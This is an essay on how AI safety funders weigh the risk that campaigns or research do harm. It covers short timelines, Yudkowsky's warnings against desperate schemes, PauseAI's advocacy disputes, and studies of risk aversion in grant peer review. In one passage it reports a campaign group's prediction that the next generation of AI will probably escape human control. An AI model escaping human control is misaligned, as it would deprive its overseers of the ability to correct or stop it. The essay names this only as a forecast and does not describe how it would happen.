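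The claim is more plausible for changes that all push in one useful direction, such as slowing AI down. If speed causes most of the danger, a clumsy delay may be nearly as good as a careful one. But a small delay may be worth little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about superhuman AI for decades. In his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that closing 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, not save 5% of the people at risk.

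### When time is short

If timelines are short, a failed project can harm fewer later efforts, but there is also less time to repair the damage. Suppose a campaign has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 20% chance of provoking a backlash soon after it starts. The table shows its expected impact under three assumptions about the harm.

| What the backlash does | 2 years left | 10 years left |
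|---|---|---|
| 20 units of harm a year until AI arrives | 22 | −10 |
| 20 units of harm a year until the field repairs the damage after three years | 22 | 18 |
| 100 units of harm, but only if the damage remains when governments make a crucial decision just before AI arrives; repair takes three years | 10 | 30 |

If the damage builds up year by year and nobody can repair it, a short timeline makes the campaign much safer. If the damage can be repaired, the short timeline's advantage shrinks from 32 units to 4. If only the state of politics at one decisive moment matters, a short timeline makes the campaign riskier, because a backlash would still be fresh when governments decided.

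A short timeline has a more predictable effect on the value of waiting. Suppose a campaign has an expected gain of 30 units and a 20% chance of causing a backlash that does 100 units of harm, so starting at once is worth 10 units. A year of research would identify half of the cases in which the campaign would cause a backlash, which would halve the expected harm from 20 units to 10. With ten years left, a year's delay might reduce the expected gain by a tenth, to 27 units, so waiting is worth 17. With two years left, the delay might halve the gain to 15 units, so waiting is worth only 5. The funder should then start at once and accept twice as much expected harm, although it gives each unit of harm the same weight as before.

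But haste can also make the campaign more dangerous. If the funder skips its usual checks and the chance of a backlash rises from 20% to 30%, starting at once has an expected value of zero, and delaying is better despite the value lost by waiting.

Funders can estimate some of these effects. A legislative calendar helps show what would be lost by a delay. A funder can give a sample of applications both a quick review and a full one to learn how many dangers the quick review misses. It can also ask legislators' staff how long they were reluctant to meet similar groups because of past campaigns. But nobody can measure the overall chance of catastrophe, or how much one campaign changes it. A funder should therefore give more weight to an argument about a particular deadline than to a general feeling that the situation is desperate.

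A funder that wrongly expects short timelines may cause harm that damages later work. In the first row of the table, the campaign is worth funding only if the two-year timeline has at least a 31% chance of being right. Campaigners were still asking governments for a halt more than three years after the 2023 discussion, so there were later efforts that an earlier campaign could have damaged. This is weak evidence about whether the much shorter timelines forecast in 2026 are right.

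False alarms might also make people stop listening, although this doesn't seem to have happened yet. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Although Lichtenberg (2026) points out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, Coxon's spread much further.

### Desperate measures

In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to make superhuman AI safe, but in the same essay he warned against desperate schemes. He suggested measuring progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that doubling the odds counts as one step up and halving them as one step down, however high the risk. On that measure, a project that might either double or halve the odds needs at least an even chance of helping, so pessimists have no special reason to accept more risk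 of harm.

He mainly objected to how people reason when they feel doomed. They assume that some obstacle will disappear, because otherwise everyone dies anyway, and then do the same with the next obstacle. A plan that needs three such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, can work in only 0.8% of cases. He thought such plans were usually harmful, because the people who invent them dismiss objections in the same way. The plans also take resources from people who might be ready to use an unexpected opportunity.

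Yudkowsky thinks survival is very unlikely, but when a reader proposed reviving strategies that people had rejected as too risky, he replied that he would be more cheerful about ones that don't destroy the remaining hope when they fail. Even pessimism this strong does not require a high tolerance for harm.

*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from the same month, criticized the gloomy framing but agreed about bad plans. Its advice comes from card games, where a losing player looks for the few draws that could still win and plays as though one will come. A commenter objected that card players know which draws could save them, while people trying to prevent a catastrophe do not. Someone who bets everything on one visible way out may unknowingly ruin other ways out.

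Another commenter thought that people facing doom tend to choose extreme strategies that use up others' willingness to cooperate and don't solve the problem. A third pointed out that doing huge damage is much easier than solving the problem. If one dangerous plan cancels out the benefit of ten good ones, a message that inspires nine good plans for each dangerous one makes things worse. The reply's author answered that people drawn to destructive plans are often bad at carrying them out.

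None of this is based on measurements, and Yudkowsky's claim that desperate schemes usually do harm is a judgement about human nature. It seems right about plans that need secrecy, deception or violence, where failure hurts everyone associated with the cause. In his 2026 essay, he adds that unlawful violence would not achieve its aim, because other researchers and companies would replace any that were stopped. He wants an international treaty that governments enforce. Seeking one is extremely ambitious and will probably fail, but a funder can accept a high chance of failure without accepting harmful methods.

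The objection is weaker against an ordinary public campaign. A failed petition doesn't much reduce trust in the cause just because its supporters wrote it in desperation.

### The case for an emergency campaign

Campaigners reply that caution can also do harm. PauseAI's *Into the endgame*, published in 2026 by an international group that campaigns for a halt, predicts that the next generation of AI will probably escape human control or cause a large-scale catastrophe. If so, there may be no later efforts for caution to protect. When a book Yudkowsky co-wrote came out in 2025, he said that anything short of an effective treaty to shut AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

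Some campaigners also doubt that technical research can finish in time. A commenter on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) thought alignment was so far behind AI's abilities that even a lot more money probably wouldn't be enough. On this view, a campaign does less harm by drawing people away from research or making researchers' work harder. But damage to later political efforts matters as much as before, and if anything more, because a person who has given up on research depends more on politics.

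Campaigners treated Coxon's resignation as an emergency. According to Forlini (2026), his post had more than 150 million views within two days but lacked guidance on what the public should do. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI, urged people who work on AI safety to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and politicians. Fournes thought the opportunity might not come again, and listed requests that included a treaty between the United States and China and a summit in Britain. Volunteers didn't need to be experts, but Fournes preferred them to work through existing organisations.

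A volunteer can respond to such an opening within days, but a funder usually can't find, check and pay a new group that fast, so most of the useful money has to arrive earlier. The campaigners Da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026) that a movement must exist before a political window opens in order to use it. *Explaining the Joke*, by a PauseAI organiser, adds that policies designed during a crisis are likely to be poor. These are good reasons to fund preparation early, when a funder still has time to check for possible harm.

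They also dispute how much harm campaigns do. In response to the worry about clumsy letters, Da Rui and Fournes say that politicians mostly notice how many voters write and how much they care, while experts supply the arguments. They report that a member of the European Parliament agreed with PauseAI but said she needed more public support before she could act. One politician's remark isn't enough to show how much difference letters make, but the lack of public support she described is a problem that another policy paper wouldn't solve.

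*Explaining the Joke* notes that people who dislike protesters' methods may still say they support the cause, but this counts in the protest's favour only if they didn't support it already. The post also says that PauseAI does not take part in disruptive civil disobedience. Others want a harsher tone. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) says there is "no more time or use for appeasement".

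PauseAI has since had to deal with that disagreement. In 2026 it publicly withdrew support from PauseAI US, a separate organisation, over attacks on the character of people who work at AI companies. One commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* summarised the American group's argument that confrontation is justified because there is an emergency, people ignore polite criticism, anger may be the first step to changing someone's mind, and public criticism brings in donors and recruits. The commenter didn't find this argument decisive, and thought harsh moral condemnation had not worked very well in animal advocacy.

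Several commenters thought the confrontations had lost the movement allies. One gave the example of safety researchers inside AI companies, who could write papers for campaigners to show politicians but have little reason to help people who want to put them on trial. Another thought large funders had become angry with PauseAI partly because of PauseAI US's actions. Defenders appealed to the "radical flank effect", in which an extreme group makes a moderate one look more reasonable. The commenter who named the effect said scholars of social movements roughly agree that it works, but the commenter had a low opinion of the field's methods and hadn't examined the research.

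These are impressions from people who had taken sides, but they show one way the damage can spread. A funder who funds a confrontational group should count the effects on other groups with a similar name or cause, since outsiders may not tell them apart.

Da Rui and Fournes also take possible harm seriously. They list ways their movement could go wrong and judge how reversible each would be. They think a reputation for hating technology could be reversed, but only slowly. They think an association with violence could be reversed if the movement acted fast but would be catastrophic if it didn't, so PauseAI refuses to ally with anyone who advocates violence. On a two-year timeline, damage that is slow to repair may as well be permanent, so their safeguards become more valuable when time is short.

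### A campaign for a halt and work on verifiable standards

Suppose a funder is choosing between a mass campaign for a halt and technical work on standards that outsiders can check, such as ways for countries to confirm that nobody is training a forbidden AI system. The campaign is more likely to change politics suddenly, for better or worse, so a high risk of catastrophe could lower its break-even chance. The technical work can also do harm, such as by reassuring people too much, but experts can test a method before anyone relies on it.

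Short timelines can hurt both technical research and movement building. A technical project that needs three years will be too late if AI arrives in two. A new movement may also be too late, since da Rui and Fournes expect theirs to need two to three years to reach critical mass. A funder with a two-year timeline should favour campaigners who already have volunteers and contacts, and researchers who can finish a usable method within months.

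Campaigning and technical work also affect each other's value. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for a pause. They think their movement can help with public demand, political will in major countries and readiness to use a sudden opening. They leave agreement among experts and leaders, and the technical framework, mostly to others. Suppose a halt requires only that governments want it and that they can check whether others comply. If the chances of these are now 10% and 20%, a halt has a 2% chance. Suppose also that a successful campaign would raise the first chance to 20%, a backlash would cut it to 5%, and technical work would raise the second to 50%.

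| | Chance of a halt without the technical work | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 2% | 5% |
| Successful campaign | 4% | 10% |
| Campaign that causes a backlash | 1% | 2.5% |

The technical work raises the value of a successful campaign from 2 points to 5, and the loss from a backlash from 1 point to 2.5. A funder who has paid for good verification methods therefore has more reason to support a competent campaign and more to lose from a careless one. If success and backlash are the only possible outcomes, the campaign breaks even at a one-in-three chance of success, with or without the technical work. If a backlash would remove all chance of agreement, the campaign needs an even chance of success to break even.

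Trazzi, who organises protests against the AI race, distinguishes people who work on making superintelligence safe from people who try to stop the race. Trazzi also describes others who want both groups to have enough resources because nobody knows which approach will work. Another reason to fund both advocacy for a halt and research on verifying one is that a halt nobody can verify may not last, and a verification method is of little use if no government wants a halt.

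The cautious commenter's test of whether a project's aims are specific, achievable and verifiable is useful for choosing a campaign. PauseAI asks governments for a treaty that would stop anyone from training the most powerful AI until people can make it safe and democracies can control it. This request specifies the activity to stop, but not which systems count as the most powerful or who decides when the pause can end. In 2026 the group removed the word "temporary" because some people thought it implied a short pause.

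Fournes argues that a movement needs one simple demand and that policy organisations can work out the details. This is reasonable for a slogan, but a funder can still ask which organisation will do that work and whether the details will be ready when politicians ask for them. If no organisation will do it in time, a funder with short timelines should pay for that work before paying to expand the movement.

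## Are funders in practice too cautious?

A funder might refuse a theoretical research project because it will probably fail, a public campaign because it might provoke a backlash, or a sound but odd proposal because supporting it would be embarrassing. People who call funders too cautious may mean any of these. Researchers have mostly measured the first kind of caution, about failure, and nearly all their evidence comes from science funding, where a failed project usually wastes money but does little other damage.

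### Do science funders avoid risky research?

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder of biomedical research, is known for tolerating early failure. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared its investigators with a matched group of scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of such research. The HHMI investigators used more novel keywords in their papers and produced both more hits and more flops. These results are consistent with greater risk-taking, but Stephan and Franzoni (2023) point out that the cause is unclear. HHMI may have picked bolder scientists, or its longer grants and tolerance of early failure may have made ordinary scientists bolder.

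In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 cycles of the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. At the end of each cycle, a scientist can compete for a renewal. They measured each grant's risk in four ways, using the papers it produced in its first cycle, and compared how often the riskiest tenth and the safest tenth won renewal.

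| Measure of risk | Gap in renewal rate | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|
| A wide gap between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 points | 20.5% |
| Papers that later researchers cite while ignoring the earlier work behind them | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| Topics new to the scientist | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| Topics that no other funded scientist in the same area proposed to study | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

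These gaps remained after Azoulay and Greenblatt controlled for differences between scientists, grants and institutions. But they could not see the proposals, so they inferred risk from results. A grant with a wide gap between its best and worst papers has produced some weak ones, and reviewers may have been reacting to those. The data also cover only people who had already won a first grant. Azoulay and Greenblatt think this makes the penalty look smaller than it is, since panels may have turned away the riskiest applicants at that first stage.

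A penalty for risk may be justified, since scientists may be overconfident about their own long shots, and a panel should then mark them down. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the NIH goes too far, because the penalty is larger for new investigators and tends to be larger in novel areas, where reviewers have the least basis for a firm opinion. Among renewed grants, patents also cited work from the riskier ones more often. This could be because panels held risky grants to a higher standard, or because risky research leads to more patents when it goes well.

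Novel grants were renewed more often than average, unlike risky ones. But novelty counted against new proposals in an experiment at a leading medical university. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 faculty members, who produced 2,130 evaluations. A proposal that was one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower. Both results can be right if panels are wary of new ideas at first but become less so once a scientist has produced results.

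Evidence from Europe also suggests that funders avoid risk. According to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), scientists with a record of novel work received lower ratings and fewer grants from a Swiss programme, and the European Research Council penalised high-risk research when selecting grants. Early-career scientists who won the Council's grants then did more risky research than those it rejected, but established scientists who won grants did not. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (2018), a review of 105 studies by Guthrie and colleagues, called peer review "probably anti-innovation".

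In *Peer review* (2022), Gallo and Schmaling had 605 experienced reviewers score mock assessments of proposals. The risks described in an assessment predicted its score more strongly than the strengths did, but reviewers' own tolerance for risk did not predict the scores. If that holds elsewhere, hiring bolder reviewers would change little, because the task of reviewing leads even bold people to look for flaws.

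### Should one enthusiast be enough?

Agencies usually rank proposals by their average score. As Carson and colleagues explain in *Choose Your Moments* (2023), novel ideas are less likely to get high marks from every reviewer, so averaging puts them at a disadvantage. One remedy is a "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given its reviewers golden tickets since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of them.

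Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested whether one reviewer's enthusiasm is a good reason to accept a paper. The study used the published reviews of 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, and compared ways of choosing which to accept if the conference had taken 10% more papers. The papers with the next-highest average scores went on to reach a mean citation percentile 7.75 points above that of papers with one unusually keen reviewer (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Choosing papers with one unusually keen reviewer was about as good as choosing at random.

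A funder who wants to take more chances should therefore be wary of letting whoever is most excited decide. But an average percentile is a poor measure for hits-based giving. A paper that founds a new field can score at most 100, barely more than a merely successful one, so Wang's main comparison could understate the value of a rule that finds a few enormous successes. Wang also cites a study of ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, which found that staff preferred proposals that divided reviewers, with no significant loss in short-term performance.

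The size of a funder's budget can matter more than its selection rule. When an economic stimulus briefly let one NIH institute fund 165 grants below its usual cut-off, their citation impact per dollar showed no clear difference from that of 458 grants above it. Proposals just under a funder's bar may be nearly as good as those just over it. If so, funders could miss fewer opportunities by lowering the bar, without becoming more tolerant of risk.

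### What carries over to catastrophic risk

None of these studies measured caution about harm. Refusing to fund a risky project can be too cautious in cell biology but correct in AI policy, where a failed project may do damage.

The science evidence therefore applies best to AI safety work that resembles science, such as theoretical research whose failures mostly waste money and time. Even there, the studies rely on citations and patents, which are weak evidence of whether a paper made a catastrophe less likely. Funders would also find it hard to be as patient as HHMI if AI may transform the world in two or three years.

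The experimental methods may transfer better than the findings. Azoulay (2023) urged the NIH to use its data on rejected applications and to run randomised trials of changes to peer review. An AI safety funder could copy Boudreau and colleagues' design by taking 150 old applications, randomly assigning each to several grantmakers, and testing whether an unusual method or a high chance of failure lowers the score. This wouldn't require knowing which projects reduced the risk of catastrophe. The experiment would measure how strongly grantmakers react to risk, but not whether they react too strongly.

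### How people divide money among risks

People can also misallocate money in a way that looks prudent. Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked participants in an experiment to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks. Humanity must survive all of them, so the chances multiply. If it has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, its overall chance is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% lifts the overall chance to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% lifts it only to 3.2%, even though the second improvement looks much larger.

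On average, participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues think the usual way of presenting options encourages this. Projects are listed with their individual risk reduction per dollar, much as groceries are labelled with a price per ounce. Shoppers can compare items one at a time because the value of one doesn't depend on the others, but the value of a project depends on which others are funded. They suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets instead, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk.

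A commenter named Vasco objected that real risks are far smaller than those in the experiment, and that when every risk is small, adding up the separate reductions gives nearly the right answer. Elga agreed. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, reducing the first risk by one percentage point is worth only 10% more than reducing the second by the same amount. If the chance of surviving the first risk is 80% instead, it is worth about 24% more.

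The effect is large for a pessimist. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of surviving AI and a 99% chance of surviving pandemics should value a one-point reduction in AI risk about five times as highly as a one-point reduction in pandemic risk. If that person funds both evenly for the sake of balance, they give up much of the risk reduction their money could have achieved. The participants in the experiment may have added where they should have multiplied, so the mistake needn't involve fear of failure, harm or embarrassment. Because the participants weren't professional grantmakers, the experiment identifies an error to look for in funders' budgets but doesn't establish that funders make it.

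### Does funding discourage ambitious research?

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Dan Braun started an argument about caution in the field. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun wished that the typical safety researcher would choose more ambitious problems, and thought that jobs and funding both discouraged this. Braun wrote the post mainly to thank people who had tried such work and failed. Braun's examples of valuable ambitious work included the theory of deep learning and agent foundations, which studies the basic principles of how goal-directed systems reason and act.

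One commenter agreed about jobs, since companies steer their staff towards the companies' current problems, but not about funding. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving then said they could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the past year to people who wanted to reduce the risk from misaligned AI and were using mathematics to look for stronger safety guarantees. That was more than Coefficient had spent on its two flagship requests for proposals in 2023 and 2024. The grantmaker said this limited how strong the bias could be but didn't prove there was none, and wanted to spend more.

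The $40 million is at most 4% of what Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety in 2026, but it comes from a list made from memory using a narrow definition. The $40 million also can't include the $160 million grant to Resolution, whose plans are not cautious. Other funders support similar work. ARIA, the British government's agency for speculative research, is funding 15 projects through *Mathematics for Safe AI* at up to £500,000 each, or at most £7.5 million in total.

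These sums make it hard to believe that funders avoid ambitious research altogether. Whether they fund enough of it depends on what they turned down and on how promising such research is, and commenters disagreed about how promising it is. The person who rejected Braun's claim about funding was glad that people had tried agent foundations but not eager for more of it, and thought that research on models' inner workings had probably been bad for the field because able people could have done something better. Another saw nothing wrong with a higher bar for ambitious projects, because they are harder to do well. By contrast, the researcher who announced a return to the Alignment Research Center in *Returning to ARC* calls its agenda "an ambitious bet" and thinks the safety community undervalues such work, but this researcher had just chosen that work over other offers and so is not a neutral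 judge.

Braun later explained that the post was not meant to blame grantmakers for something they could easily fix. A project without short-term milestones, led by someone without a conventional record, is hard for anyone to assess. One commenter guessed that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate such proposals, and that most of them prefer their own ideas. Braun had seen that leading researchers on models' inner workings get far fewer requests to assess proposals than they could handle. If so, some rejections that look like fear of failure happen because funders didn't ask the right person, which they could change with little effort.

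Low pay may be a bigger obstacle to ambitious work than a lack of grants. Braun thought one independent researcher with funding could earn more than ten times as much doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for higher salaries and more computing power. This should help them compete for staff, but giving proven groups bigger budgets is a different kind of ambition from funding unknown groups whose projects are unlikely to succeed.

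### Do funders favour research over advocacy?

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, thought funders were making a different mistake by supporting too much research and too little advocacy. He estimated in 2025 that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and believed it needed the opposite, because research has little effect unless someone turns it into law. To explain the imbalance, he looked up the careers of the people who make AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures.

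He found one person with clear expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each borderline case as half an advocate and each of the ten as 15% of one, which gave the equivalent of five advocates. The same method gave 19 researchers, nearly four for every advocate. The weights are arbitrary, and he included jobs that Longview had not yet filled. But even if every borderline case counts as a full advocate and none as a researcher, researchers still outnumber advocates by more than two to one.

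Green-Lowe concluded that grantmakers fund research because they are researchers. The census can't establish this. A field that began among academics would have few experienced advocates to hire or fund, even if nobody was biased. Funders may also have hesitated because they weren't sure which policies would help, the reason Open Philanthropy gave in 2020 for preferring research and training to campaigns for particular goals. That would be caution about doing harm, which may or may not have been excessive. Green-Lowe also had a stake in the answer, since all five funders had refused to fund his group, which had stopped work.

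We learn more from the refusals he published than from the census. Open Philanthropy doubted the group's political skills and its lobbying record. It also said it set an especially high bar for organisations of this legal type, which may lobby freely, because "heightened sensitivities" and worse tax treatment made money for them scarce. Longview had more promising policy projects than its donors could pay for. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that the group didn't clearly distinguish unreliable AI from AI that might kill everyone, and that it might sacrifice clarity to gain influence. One evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund did not know Washington well and had relied mainly on people who did.

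So a single applicant faced doubts about its competence, its cost and its possible side effects, and perhaps some concern for a funder's or donor's reputation. Calling all of this "caution" hides that each doubt needs a different answer. Better evidence of the group's influence in Congress might have answered the doubts about competence, but it would not have changed the tax rules.

Green-Lowe wanted funders to hire experienced advocates and to score applications against published criteria, as many ordinary foundations do. Advocates could judge more accurately which campaigns would backfire, which might lead funders to make more advocacy grants or fewer. Published criteria would help applicants, but science funders already have them and still seem to penalise risk. NIH reviewers score each proposal on five dimensions before giving an overall mark. *Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento 2025),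 a registered plan for a field experiment, suggests the problem may be that this overall mark mixes up risk and return. The experiment will test whether different ways of scoring can reveal reviewers' aversion to risk.

A rubric that gives points for countable results, such as meetings with legislators, could make funders more cautious about failure, because speculative projects have few such results. Separate scores for the chance of failure, the chance of harm and the trouble a project might cause the funder would be more useful. The funder could then see when a project scored badly mainly because of the risk to the funder itself.

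The clearest sign of caution about reputation comes from a single case, the Long-Term Future Fund. Its supporters argued in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* that it was one of the few organisations to back early-stage researchers outside the major companies and "weirder" projects that might have a large impact. They estimated that $1 million would pay for about ten years of one person's work. Yet the fund's managers themselves named legal and reputational risks to the charity that housed it among their reasons for closing it.

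### Why track records are hard to read

Publishing how grants turned out can't show whether a funder is too cautious, because the results leave out the projects it refused. Even a perfect version of Nuño Sempere's 2021 review of past grants by the Long-Term Future Fund would have this gap. If 16 of a fund's 20 grants succeed, the managers may be excellent judges, or they may have turned away long shots that were worth more than all 20 together. Wang could test the golden ticket only because rejected conference papers stay public and other researchers can cite them, whereas rejected proposals for safety projects usually disappear.

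Public lists of grants have the same gap. Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from public sources, so it leaves out grants that funders keep private. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists how much funders plan to spend in 2026, such as $100 million by Macroscopic Ventures and $20–40 million by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but these totals don't show how risky the funded projects will be.

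Funders publicly describe successes such as MATS more readily than failures, which can embarrass grantees. They also keep some successes confidential, so outsiders have an incomplete record of both successes and failures.

Suppose one funder makes 50 modest grants, of which 40 succeed and do 1 unit of good each. A bolder funder also makes 50, of which 4 succeed and do 20 units each. If its failures did no harm, the bolder funder did twice as much good, with 80 units against 40. But if 10 of them did 5 units of harm each, its total is only 30, less than the modest funder's. Both could publish the same number of impressive stories, so to tell whether the field needs more boldness, we would also have to know how much harm the failed grants did, which funders are reluctant to discuss.

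Secrecy about failure may also affect how much risk people take. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people with strong reputations take more risks when their failures are more likely to stay on the record, and fewer when only their successes become more visible. Many people assume the opposite, that privacy makes people braver because nobody will see them fail. The model is about research careers, and nobody has tested its predictions. If it applies to grantmakers, funders who celebrate their successes and hide their failures are encouraging their most respected staff to take fewer risks.

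A funder that follows up the projects it refused would learn more if it had recorded its main reason when it refused each one, such as a low chance of success, possible harm, cost or risk to its own reputation. If most of the projects it refused because of possible harm found money elsewhere and did no damage, the funder should give its fears of harm a little less weight.
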